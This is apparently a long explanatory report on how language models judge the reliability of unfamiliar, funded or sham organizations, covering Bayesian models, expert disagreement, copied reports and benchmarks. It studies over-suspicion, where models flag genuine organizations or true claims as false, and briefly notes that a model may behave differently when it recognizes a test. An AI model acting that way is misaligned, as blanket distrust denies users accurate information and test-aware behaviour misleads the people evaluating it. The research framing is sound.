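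A source that lies systematically would be different, since its claims would be evidence for the opposite. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, note that the Bovens and Hartmann model can't represent such a source. They compare it with a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson that can represent one, but they find it problematic that the listener's starting assumptions about a source in Olsson's model can determine whether its report counts for or against a claim.

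The assumption that a reliable source never errs is also unrealistic, as the World Health Organization's early statements about COVID-19 show. An agency's *r* should therefore stay below 1 even on its own subject. With *r* at 0.95, an agency's report raises the probability of a claim from 50 percent to about 98 percent, but if other evidence had put the claim at 5 percent, the report raises it only to 67 percent.

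### Choosing between experts who disagree

The parent's search may also turn up a university group that contradicts the institute. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone without expertise can justifiably choose between two experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- whether additional experts agree
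- how other experts rate the two, including through credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record of being right

Goldman thinks the track record may be the best of these. A layperson can't check most expert claims when the expert makes them, but can often check them later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in the year 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, a model can check whether an institute's earlier forecasts came true or whether later studies confirmed its measurements. A new institute's lack of a record is a reason to give its claims less weight, but it isn't evidence against the institute.

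Arguments are harder to use. A novice who can't judge the evidence directly may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as an inconclusive sign of expertise and warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. Language models have made polished arguments easy to produce, so the polish of a forty-page report is now very weak evidence of expertise. But a model is seldom a complete novice. It can often detect that a study had no control group or that a conclusion goes beyond the data, and it should make such checks before considering anyone's credentials.

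Some philosophers doubt that tests like these work. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that judging the experts instead of the issue won't reliably give a novice a better-justified view. If that is right, a model that can't settle a question from the evidence should often report the disagreement without taking a side.

### Findings that suit the sponsor

Goldman illustrates the test of interests with a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions 38 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may fund studies of their most promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

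In the witness model, a sponsor's interest changes *a*, the chance that an unreliable institute would make the claim anyway. Suppose the gas industry funds the institute, and an unreliable institute with that funding would report no risk from gas stoves 95 percent of the time and a risk 5 percent of the time. With *h* and *r* still at 0.5, a finding of no risk raises the probability of no risk to only 67 percent, compared with 75 percent without the sponsor. A finding of harm would raise the probability of harm to 95 percent, because an unreliable institute would hardly ever report it. Learning about the sponsor may also lower *r*, which would weaken both findings, but the one that suits the sponsor would still lose more.

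A finding that suits an organization's funder is therefore still evidence, but weak evidence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that research with industry support tends to fit the industry's interests even when the scientists are honest, because a company can fund people whose work already suits it. It also describes "distraction science", which is sound research that draws attention to other causes of a harm. For example, an institute funded by the gas industry could publish excellent papers on mold as a cause of asthma. A model that checked only whether each paper was correct would miss the bias in what the institute chose to study.

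### Whether models discount interested speakers

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether models take speakers' motives into account. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a game of counting colored dots and could revise their answers after seeing another player's. They moved further toward an answer they had supposedly spied on than toward one the other player offered as advice. People do the same, which makes sense because advice can be strategic.

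In another experiment, ten models judged recommendations in finance, real estate and medicine. The researchers varied how close the speaker was to the listener and what the speaker gained from the recommendation. Each model rated the speaker's trustworthiness and incentive, and separately rated the quality of the recommended option. The researchers used a formula from cognitive science to predict the third rating from the first two, then measured the correlation between the predicted and actual quality ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

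They then gave three of the models transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The ranges below cover four versions of the prompt.

| Model | Simple scenarios, average | Real sponsorships | Real sponsorships, with a reminder about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
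| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The models reasoned sensibly about motives in short scenarios but hardly at all with real advertisements. The reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped only partly. The formula generally fitted long transcripts worse than short ones, so other details may have distracted the models.

These correlations measure consistency rather than gullibility, so a model that rated every advertised product as poor could score close to zero without having believed anyone. Every channel also had a paying sponsor, so incentives probably varied less than in the scenarios, and that alone would lower the correlations. All the models are old, too. Three reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o even in the simple scenarios, with DeepSeek-R1 averaging only 0.33, but that may not hold for current reasoning models.

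If the pattern persists, a model reading a forty-page report may forget who paid for it. It would be safer for the model to identify the funder first and, before reading the findings, write down how much weight to give a finding that favors the funder.

### Ten pages that cite one report

Suppose the search returns ten pages saying gas stoves are harmless, and all ten rely on the institute's report. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why they count as one source. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If someone repeats whatever the first source says, true or not, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so their agreement adds no evidence, no matter how many others do the same.

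In the witness model, with all three numbers at 0.5, the first report raises the claim's probability to 75 percent, and nine copies of that report don't change it. A matching report from a second, independent institute would raise it to 90 percent. A second study by the same institute would raise it to 83 percent, because repeated agreement suggests that the source isn't a randomizer. Bovens and Hartmann show that a repeat from the same source can be worth more than a report from a new one if the listener initially distrusts the sources and an unreliable source would rarely make the claim. But this assumes that an unreliable source decides what to report independently each time. If a sponsor's wishes determine everything the institute publishes, its second study adds nothing.

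In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Whoever is right, some repetition carries information. An editor who checks press releases and rejects the bad ones adds evidence for a release by printing it, whereas ten websites that post every release they receive add none.

Copying is common even in ordinary news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that at least 18.9 percent of 200,000 English-language articles were near-copies of an article in another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Software that compares wording caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. A test that looked for new names in the later article caught most of the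 rewrites, but only 17 percent of the articles that journalists had derived from the same source.

Models tend to count copies of a report as confirmation, but telling them about the copying can make them overcorrect. Metales and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro false claims about invented people. It accepted 64 percent of them after one report and 76 percent after three identical ones. When told in a note that the three were reprints of one story, it accepted none. Reprints add no independent evidence, so acceptance should have dropped to about 64 percent. The model accepted true claims at nearly the same rates, so the note would have led it to reject those too. When it could answer "Unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note, which is better than rejecting them.

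Some current models can do this arithmetic. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models three reports from each of two sources and stated how correlated the errors within each source were. Three matching reports from one source should count as three if their errors are independent, as one if they are copies, and as something in between otherwise. At one intermediate setting the correct count was 1.70, which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 2.64, and it counted pure copies as 2.91 instead of 1.

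An instruction to use only each source's earliest report made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because it discarded good evidence. Developers should therefore be careful with a blanket rule to count each source once. Search results also aren't labeled with how much they depend on one another, so a model has to work that out and then remember to use it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 always identified the medical paper that came from a separate trial, but that models that recognize such relationships can still give too much weight to several papers from one trial.

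### Leave it out, describe it or warn

The model can leave the source out, cite it with a description, or warn the user about it. Leaving it out is best if better sources answer the question, since a parent doesn't need to hear about every weak page in the results. But if the parent has already read the report or asked about the institute, leaving it out would let them go on believing it. If the model cites the source, it should put the description next to the claim, where the reader will see it. The model should warn the user only when it has specific evidence of deception and the user might otherwise rely on the source.

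| What the model found | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Unverified body | "I couldn't find anything about this institute apart from its own website. That's common for small or new organizations, so it doesn't mean the institute is fake, but I haven't relied on its report." |
| Funded body | "A gas industry association pays for most of this institute's work, according to its annual report. The finding suits the funder. It could still be right, but I'd give more weight to studies the industry didn't fund." |
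| Disputed body | "Two newspapers report that a gas company set up this institute. The institute denies it, and I couldn't find records that settle the question." |
| Fabricated body | "I wouldn't use this report. Three of the five researchers it lists say they have never worked with the institute, and its supposed partner university denies any connection. That doesn't tell us whether gas stoves affect asthma, so I looked at other research for that." |

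Each wording states the finding and how the model knows it, without giving a bare verdict. This protects genuine organizations. If an institute is 94 percent likely to be fake, about one in sixteen institutes with the same evidence against them is genuine, and calling them all fake would wrong the genuine ones. A report that three listed researchers denied involvement would be true even if the institute were genuine, and the institute could respond to it. Words such as "so-called" or "obscure" insinuate doubt without giving the user anything to check.

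*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) discusses how companies shape web pages so that AI answers will cite them. It recommends that answers disclose material commercial ties in the sources they cite, with graded labels and a short note that a tie doesn't make a claim wrong, but it warns that overlabeling can backfire and that false alarms hurt legitimate content. People already rate research lower when they learn that private money paid for it, according to work cited in *Under the Influence* (2026), so a mild label may be enough.

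### Politically contested bodies

Descriptions of think tanks and advocacy groups can easily favor one side. If a model calls the Employment Policies Institute an industry-linked group and the Economic Policy Institute simply a research organization, the user learns about only one side's interests. A model that mentions the funding, political outlook or record of one should look for the same information about the other and mention it if it matters there too. A useful test is to swap the two groups' politics, keep the other facts the same, and see whether the wording would change.

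A model can treat opposing groups evenly and still reach different verdicts on them. If one group hides its sponsor and its opponent publishes a list of donors, the model should report that difference. It can also give more weight to some factual claims than to others. Goldman argues that even if creationist scientists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a layperson would not have to side with the creationists, because their views depend more heavily on a few leaders. When critics call a group "extremist" or "anti-science", the model should name the critics and say what the group did, since such labels are often part of the dispute.

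### The objection that this favors incumbents

Track records, credentials and independent coverage take time to build, so critics can object that a model which relies on them will repeat what established institutions think and silence newcomers and dissenters. This objection is serious. Goldman himself warns that a whole field can share a bias, for instance because it has excluded people with certain viewpoints, and that agreement among its experts then means less than it seems to. A model that deferred to the World Health Organization in March 2020 would have discounted people who were right about airborne spread. If many people use the same model, they will all get the same mistake.

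In the witness model, a surprising report lowers the listener's trust in its source, as Merdes and colleagues explain. Suppose a newcomer with a 50 percent chance of being reliable reports something that the language model considers only 5 percent likely. With *a* at 0.5, the chance that the newcomer is reliable falls to 9 percent. If the consensus was wrong, the language model has lost trust in a source that was right, and it will give that source's next report little weight too.

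But a model that lowered its standards for every newcomer would help sham organizations the most, since they can claim to be new or suppressed as easily as anyone. Independent evidence can also overcome a low starting point. Under the same assumptions, four matching reports from four independent newcomers would raise the 5 percent claim to 81 percent. It is also unclear how strongly today's systems favor incumbents. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred sources with larger audiences. But *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that AI search engines lean toward established, well-referenced sites and also tend to cite less popular ones.

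A model should defer more to an institution when reputation in its field depends on accuracy. Anyone can check a weather forecast the next day, so a weather service with a good reputation has mostly earned it. Where outcomes take decades or nobody measures them, an institution can stay respected while being wrong, so the model should take a dissenter with good data more seriously. In either case, the model can present the dissenting view as a minority one and give its evidence so the user can look into it.

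## Measuring whether a model judges organizations well

A developer who wants a model to judge new organizations fairly and still catch shams needs a way to measure whether it does both. Researchers have built many tests of how models judge sources. Most cover news websites, because researchers can compare the model's answers with published ratings of those sites.

### Rating news sites

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked models to rate the credibility of 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if they did not know the site. The models saw only the web address. The 2025 revision covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and compares their ratings with a list that combines six sets of expert ratings.

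The rank correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' averaged 0.50, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation between two models' ratings averaged 0.79. The models' ratings therefore differ from the experts' in similar ways, probably because the models learned from much of the same text, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first.

Among each company's models, larger ones declined to rate more sites, especially unpopular ones, and smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org. You couldn't detect this mistake from the rating alone, because a model can give a sensible score to the wrong organization. Rank correlation also can't show whether a model is too suspicious overall. If a model lowered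 all its ratings by 0.3, their order and the correlation would stay the same.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, had six models read the homepages of 2,286 news sites and call each site reliable or unreliable, then compared the verdicts with NewsGuard's. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini called 32 percent unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. The models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites than with others. Loru and colleagues think the models learned to associate right-leaning language with misinformation because the two often appear together in the training text.

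Reading an outlet's homepage improved the models' verdicts only a little. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score, which falls with both missed and mistaken labels, was 0.78 when it saw only the web address and 0.86 when it read the page. GPT-4o mini's scores were 0.77 and 0.79. The models seem to have relied largely on what they already associated with an outlet, which doesn't help them judge an institute they have never encountered. When asked which words on a reliable site's homepage had decided the verdict, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 often gave "local news", a phrase that any lookalike news site can use.

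In one condition, an earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), let Gemini and GPT agents open pages, search the web and question another model while they judged 71 news sites. Gemini searched the web for 23 percent of the sites and GPT for 20 percent, so they did no lateral reading for most sites. But their instructions discouraged it by telling them to use search mainly as a fallback and not to look for human ratings or opinions of the outlet, which are much of what a fact-checker looks for. The figures also don't show whether searching made the agents' verdicts more accurate.

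People did the same task in the published study. They relied on rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria, while the models relied on structural features and on words associated with reputation or ideology, according to Sapienza University's summary of the research, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*. Professional fact-checkers would consider both approaches poor substitutes for finding out who runs the site.

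*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three open models with experts and the public on 47 American and German outlets. The models agreed closely with the experts, and less closely and less consistently with the public. For the American outlets, all three were closest to the views of people on the center-left. A list of 47 outlets probably contains few that a model has no information about, which may explain why the match with experts was closer than the 0.50 in Yang and Menczer's study.

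Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Their scores are out of date, but the weaknesses in the tests would affect a new model's scores too.

### Grading the sources that answers cite

Two benchmarks from 2026 grade the pages that a model cites. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put 100 questions to 12 systems and collected 3,996 pages that they cited. A language model then scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including factual accuracy, the author's accountability, openness about ownership and the site's reputation. GPT-5 scored highest overall, with 89 out of 100, and the other eleven systems scored between 78 and 83. On openness about ownership, GPT-5 averaged 4.79 and Perplexity had the lowest average, 3.81.

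The grader worked from the text of the page, where most of the historians in the fact-checking study also looked for answers. A page must be open about who owns and funds it to get full marks for ownership. Minimumwage.com would probably score well, although it never mentions the public relations firm behind it. Two graduate students graded only 45 pages to calibrate the grader, and its ownership scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.54 points. One of the researchers also works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

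In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) started from 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots. They measured the share of cited informational sites that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, considers highly credible. They split the questions into factual ones and analytical ones, which call for judgment or advice.

| Model | Highly credible, factual questions | Highly credible, analytical questions | Different sites, factual | Different sites, analytical |
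|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 75.8% | 802 | 1,338 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% | 71.7% | 5,844 | 10,033 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.2% | 70.1% | 4,950 | 6,602 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest share of credible sites among its sources and drew on far fewer sites than the other models. It may judge sources better, or it may keep to a short list of famous ones. The measure can't distinguish these two explanations, and a developer could raise a model's score by training it never to cite small patients' charities. Better sources also didn't guarantee better answers. Turning on search raised the factual accuracy of Gemini's answers from 0.867 to 0.916, barely changed GPT-5.4's and slightly lowered Claude's.

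### Asking questions and finding documents

The lateral reading track at the TREC search evaluation tests the steps that come before a verdict. *Overview of the TREC 2024 Lateral Reading Track*, by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, describes its two tasks. For each of 50 news articles, a system first wrote ten questions, ranked by importance, that a reader should ask before trusting the article. Systems then searched about 87 million web pages for documents that would answer such questions. One of the organizers' sample questions is whether Cochrane reviews are a reliable source of health care data.

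Human assessors graded each question from −1 (flawed) to 4 (excellent). The organizers counted flawed questions as 0, divided each grade by log₂(rank + 1) and added up the results, so an excellent question earned 4 points in first place and 2 in third. They divided the total by what ten excellent questions would have earned. The best system, which led GPT-4o through the task in several steps, scored 0.735, compared with 0.528 for GPT-4 given only the assessors' instructions. The best score for finding documents was 0.700 on a similar scale.

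One of the hardest questions for the search systems was "Does the 100-page report from Moab City exist?", and nearly all of them failed to find anything useful. The organizers' own system found at least six very useful documents by adding terms such as "Gabby Petito", which connected the report to a widely covered case. A genuine official report had seemed not to exist because the query lacked the right words, and the same could happen with a genuine institute.

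The track also gives a reason to be careful with automatic graders. Zhang and colleagues had a small Llama model judge whether documents were useful and compared its judgments with the assessors'. Agreement was only 0.133, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model called far too many documents useful. A larger model would probably do better, but a benchmark that relies on one should report how well its judgments match those of assessors.

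The track continued in 2025 as DRAGUN. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke kept the questions but replaced the document search with writing a sourced background report of up to 250 words to help a reader assess the article. This is closer to what a chatbot has to write. In both years, however, the subject was a news article, and an organization came up only if the article mentioned one.

### Names that belong to nothing

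In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognize that something does not exist. They made 8,000 false names by mixing words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and product brands, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and searched the web to make sure that nothing had those names. They then asked the tested models for information about these invented things. An answer counted as a false acceptance if the model responded as if the thing existed.

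A separate part of the benchmark used 5,000 short questions with answers on Wikipedia to measure how often models declined to answer. The two results are more informative together than either is alone.

| Model | Accepted something that does not exist | Declined a question about something real | Answered the real question correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
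| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 56.7% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 52.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% | 17.3% |

The small Llama model was the second best of the 13 at rejecting invented names, but it also declined five out of six questions about real things. A test that used only invented names would have made it look like an excellent judge. The comparison is rough, because a model can decline a question about a detail without doubting that the subject exists.

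All 13 models are from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are also out of date. The benchmark's closest category to institutes is invented businesses, events and brands, which every model accepted less often than invented species and medicines. GPT-4o accepted 18.7 percent of them and Llama 3.1 405B accepted 2.3 percent. Names like these may be easier to doubt than a Latin species name, and it is unclear whether an invented "International Institute" would be more like a business name or a species name.

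### Few institutes, and disputed answers

Very few tests ask a model to judge an institute, council or initiative, and none of those above compares sham bodies with equally obscure genuine ones. Even the news sites in those tests have mostly been rated already. Ceron and colleagues had no score for sites that their models cited but Media Bias/Fact Check had not rated, so their measure can't distinguish a good unrated institute from a bad one. They add that the ratings cover only Western sources. A health council in Kenya or a standards body in Vietnam is therefore likely to be missing from the ratings, and is probably also thinly covered in the training data.

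Republican politicians in the United States have accused NewsGuard of rating conservative outlets unfairly, which the company denies. Yang and Menczer report high consistency among the six sets of expert ratings behind their list, but raters who use similar criteria can agree and still make the same mistakes. Some of NewsGuard's criteria, such as having a policy on corrections, also describe how an outlet works more than whether its reports are true, so a new local site run by two honest reporters might fail them.

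The models that Loru and colleagues tested were harsher on right-leaning outlets than NewsGuard was. If NewsGuard is too harsh on those outlets, as its critics say, the models' error is larger than it appears in the study. If NewsGuard is too lenient, some of the apparent error may be good judgment. Neves and colleagues' results raise a harder problem, because a model that follows the experts will disagree with much of the public, and no measurement can determine whose view should be the reference.

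A test of official-sounding bodies can avoid some of this by asking narrower questions. For example, it can ask whether an institute's listed researchers work there, which people on both sides of politics can check, rather than whether the institute is "credible", which has no factual answer. Questions about front groups fall between these two, so a tester should include only groups whose hidden sponsor has been revealed by court records, leaked documents or the sponsor's own admission.

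### Separating good judgment from suspicion

Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 sham bodies and 100 genuine but obscure ones. Model A flags 80 of the shams and wrongly flags 20 of the genuine bodies. Model B flags 95 of the shams and wrongly flags 60 of the genuine bodies. If the developer reported only the results for the shams, Model B would rank higher.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates two things that this headline mixes up. It treats each body as giving the judge some impression of suspiciousness. Shams look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge flags everything above some threshold. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The *response criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them.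 With H for the share of shams flagged and F for the share of genuine bodies flagged, the formulas are:

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]*

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell the groups apart. A negative c means the judge calls a body a sham on little evidence.

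| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shams flagged, of 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Genuine bodies flagged, of 100 | 20 | 60 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | 0.25 |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.39 |
| c | 0 | −0.95 |
| Share of accusations that are right, if 1 body in 10 is a sham | 31% | 15% |

Model B catches more shams because it rates every organization as more suspicious, but it is worse at telling shams from genuine bodies. Given a randomly chosen sham and a randomly chosen genuine body, Model A would rate the sham as more suspicious 88 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for Model B.

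The last row applies the rates assuming, as in the earlier example, that one unfamiliar body in ten is a sham. Among 1,000 bodies, Model A would accuse 260, of which 80 are shams. Model B would accuse 635, of which 95 are shams. Model B would therefore catch 15 more shams than Model A but accuse 360 more genuine organizations.

If missing a sham were disastrous, a developer might accept the 60 genuine bodies that Model B flags, but making Model A more suspicious would still be better. If Model A's threshold were lowered until it also caught 95 shams, it would flag about 48 genuine bodies. This estimate assumes that the model's impressions of shams and of genuine bodies follow bell curves of equal width. A tester can check this by having the models state how suspicious they are of each body.

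Chance could easily produce the 0.29 gap in d′ with only 100 bodies of each kind, because the gap's standard error is about 0.32 if the two models' errors are independent. A tester would need nearly 500 of each kind to bring the standard error down to half the gap. The difference in c is much too large to be chance, even with 100 of each kind.

In Loru and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 35 percent of the reliable sites and between 85 and 97 percent of the unreliable ones. By the same formulas, its c was between −0.33 and −0.75, which puts it on the suspicious side by NewsGuard's standard. In the extreme case of blanket distrust, a model that flags 99 of 100 shams and 99 of 100 genuine bodies has a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.33.

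### A test that crosses names with facts

To find out how much a name matters, a tester needs shams with impressive names, shams with plain ones, and genuine bodies of both kinds. If all the shams were called something like the International Institute for Indoor Air Standards and all the genuine bodies something like the Leeds Kitchen Air Group, a model could get a perfect score by distrusting the word "Institute". Suppose a model gives these invented results:

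| Bodies | Shams flagged | Genuine bodies flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressive names | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Plain names | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| All together | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |

The model tells shams from genuine bodies equally well in both groups, but it needs much more evidence to call a body a sham when the name is impressive. It is four times as likely to accept a sham if the name is impressive rather than plain, and four times as likely to wrongly call a genuine body a sham if the name is plain. Pooling the two groups hides this difference and gives a c of exactly 0. Whether the difference is authority bias depends on whether bodies with impressive names are more often genuine, which nobody has measured. Either way, the gap should shrink when the model can search, because what it finds about a body should then outweigh the name.

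In the cleanest version of such a test, researchers write a file of documents about each body, including its own website, register entries and outside coverage. They then swap the names between files, so that the model sees the same evidence under both names. Shah and Ozgur's fictional web, described earlier, shows that researchers can also build search around invented documents. Putting sham websites on the real internet would be more realistic, but fabrications can spread, as the invented eye disease did to chatbots' medical advice and a journal article. A second part of the test can have the model search the live web for real bodies, though their names can't be swapped.

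Some of the genuine bodies should be newer than the model's training data, such as an agency that a government set up last month. Without search, the model can't know about them, so a good answer is that it can't tell. A forced choice between "genuine" and "sham" would rule out that answer, so it is better to ask for the probability that a body is a sham. The tester can then also measure calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 percent of the bodies it gives a 20 percent chance of being shams will be shams.

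The proportion of shams in a test affects how well calibrated a model appears. In the earlier example, a fruitless search justified a 23 percent probability that an institute was a sham when one in ten were, and 73 percent when half were. A test with equal numbers of real and sham institutes would make a model that answered 23 percent look badly calibrated, even though it had weighed the evidence correctly for conditions outside the test. The tester should either tell the model what share of the institutes are shams or adjust its probabilities to match that share before scoring them.

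Running the test with and without search shows why a model fails. A model that does badly without search but well with it mainly needs to search more often. If it does badly even when given all the relevant information, more searching won't help. A third run, in which the model decides whether to search, would have been useful in Loru and colleagues' study, where the instructions make it hard to know why the agents searched so little.

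The test should also score the answers users would read. Schuster and colleagues found that models' stated trust in sources often didn't match how much those sources affected their answers. A model could give the institute a 90 percent chance of being a sham and still tell the parent that gas stoves carry no measurable risk. So the tester should also include each body in an ordinary question, along with a claim attributed to it, and record whether the answer relies on the claim, how it describes the body, and whether that description matches the evidence.

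As in AuthorityBench, half of the claims should be true and half false, for shams and genuine bodies alike. Otherwise a model could score well by treating everything a sham publishes as false. Crossing names, bodies and claims gives eight combinations, so a test with 100 bodies in each would have 800 in total. That is a lot to write by hand, so testers will probably use language models to help.

### Keeping the test useful

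Bang and colleagues noticed that language models used to invent names for a test often recognize their own inventions, so the researchers had two models invent names and a third combine them. Models also reuse certain names, such as Elena Vasquez, so a model could pass the test just by learning to distrust those names.

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data. Bang and colleagues deal with this by generating new items for each evaluation, and the models' ranking stayed much the same from one set to the next. A tester can't generate real organizations, so they have to keep part of the list private and add new organizations regularly. News coverage can also make an item easier, even if the test hasn't leaked. The International Burke Institute was a hard case in July 2026 but became easy after OpenAI's report in August, so a higher score in September could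 have come entirely from better search results.

The correct label for an organization can also change. A charity may close and a marketing company may buy its web address, a front group may start publishing its donors, or a new council may get the legal powers it had only announced. Every label therefore needs a date and supporting evidence, and the tester should recheck the labels before each run. Relying on an old page and calling a closed institute active is a different error from taking a sham organization to be legitimate. Counting the two separately shows the developer whether to work on the model's judgment or on its attention to dates.

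A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. A bare request to rate an unfamiliar institute from 0 to 1 looks like a test, and a hundred such requests in a row suggest that many of the institutes are fake, whereas a parent's question about a gas stove gives neither hint. Testers can make the questions more realistic by asking about each organization in a separate conversation, placing it among ordinary search results, and including many questions for which every source is reliable. They can then compare how often the model flags the same organizations in the realistic version and in the obvious test. If it flags far more of them in the obvious test, its score on that test is a poor guide to how it will answer the parent, and audits of chatbots in ordinary use are better evidence.

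## Training skepticism that does not become blanket distrust

A developer whose model accepts too many sham organizations can train it to be more suspicious. The model will then catch more shams, but it may also reject more genuine organizations. If the developer tests it only on shams, the change will look like better judgment. Psychologists have found a similar problem in people. Several popular ways of teaching people to spot misinformation also make them doubt accurate news, and some early studies missed this because they focused on the false items.

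### Trials on people

*Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are browser games that show players common techniques of online misinformation. This approach is called inoculation because, like a vaccine, a weak dose of misinformation is meant to protect people later. In the early studies, players rated news items before and after a game, and their ratings of false items fell. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed five of these studies in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. They separated discrimination, the ability to tell true items from false ones, from response bias, the general tendency to call items true or false. The control groups had played Tetris or done nothing. The effects below are in standard deviations.

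| Change after the game | Players | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at telling true from false | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Readier to call any item false | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The difference in discrimination is small enough to be chance, but the difference in suspicion is not.

Such a shift can easily look like learning. In two of the original experiments, people rated 18 false items and only three true ones, and the researchers left the true ones out of their main analysis. In other studies, ratings fell further for false items than for true ones, but growing suspicious of everything can produce that pattern by itself. In a hypothetical example, someone believes 95 percent of true headlines and 60 percent of false ones, then starts to demand more evidence for every headline and ends up believing 87 percent of the true ones and 40 percent of the false ones. Belief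 in false headlines has fallen by 20 points and belief in true ones by only 8, yet the person's ability to tell them apart, measured by d′, is about 1.4 both before and after.

*Mixed news about the Bad News Game* describes four replications by teams of psychology students, who increased the number of true tweets in the test. The game lowered belief in false tweets every time, but it lowered belief in true tweets by about as much. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found instead that games and videos both helped people tell true from false information without making them more suspicious overall. Its co-author Sander van der Linden also co-wrote one of the original studies of *Bad News*, so he has a stake in the answer. The meta-analysis is much larger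 than the study it contradicts, but the dispute remains open.

Other methods have had mixed results too. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, using an existing version of each and a new version intended to do less harm. In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in false claims, by 0.14 to 0.37, but four of the six also lowered belief in true claims, by 0.10 to 0.13. Only the two fact-checks widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims. In Poland, no version widened the gap, and one kind of news coverage narrowed it. In Hong Kong, the effects were not statistically significant.

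Small losses on true claims add up because people see far more true news than false. With nine true claims for every false one, a loss of 0.10 on each true claim totals 0.90, which is more than the largest gain on the false one. The same arithmetic applies to a model that encounters nine genuine institutes for every sham.

Tips seem especially likely to have the side effect of making people doubt true news. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, people who read the specific tips got better at telling AI-generated images from real news, but their average belief in real headlines was 4.40, compared with 4.90 for people who read no tips. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that tips made American adults more skeptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. People also seem to start out too skeptical in tests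 like these. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 people and found that participants were better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true.

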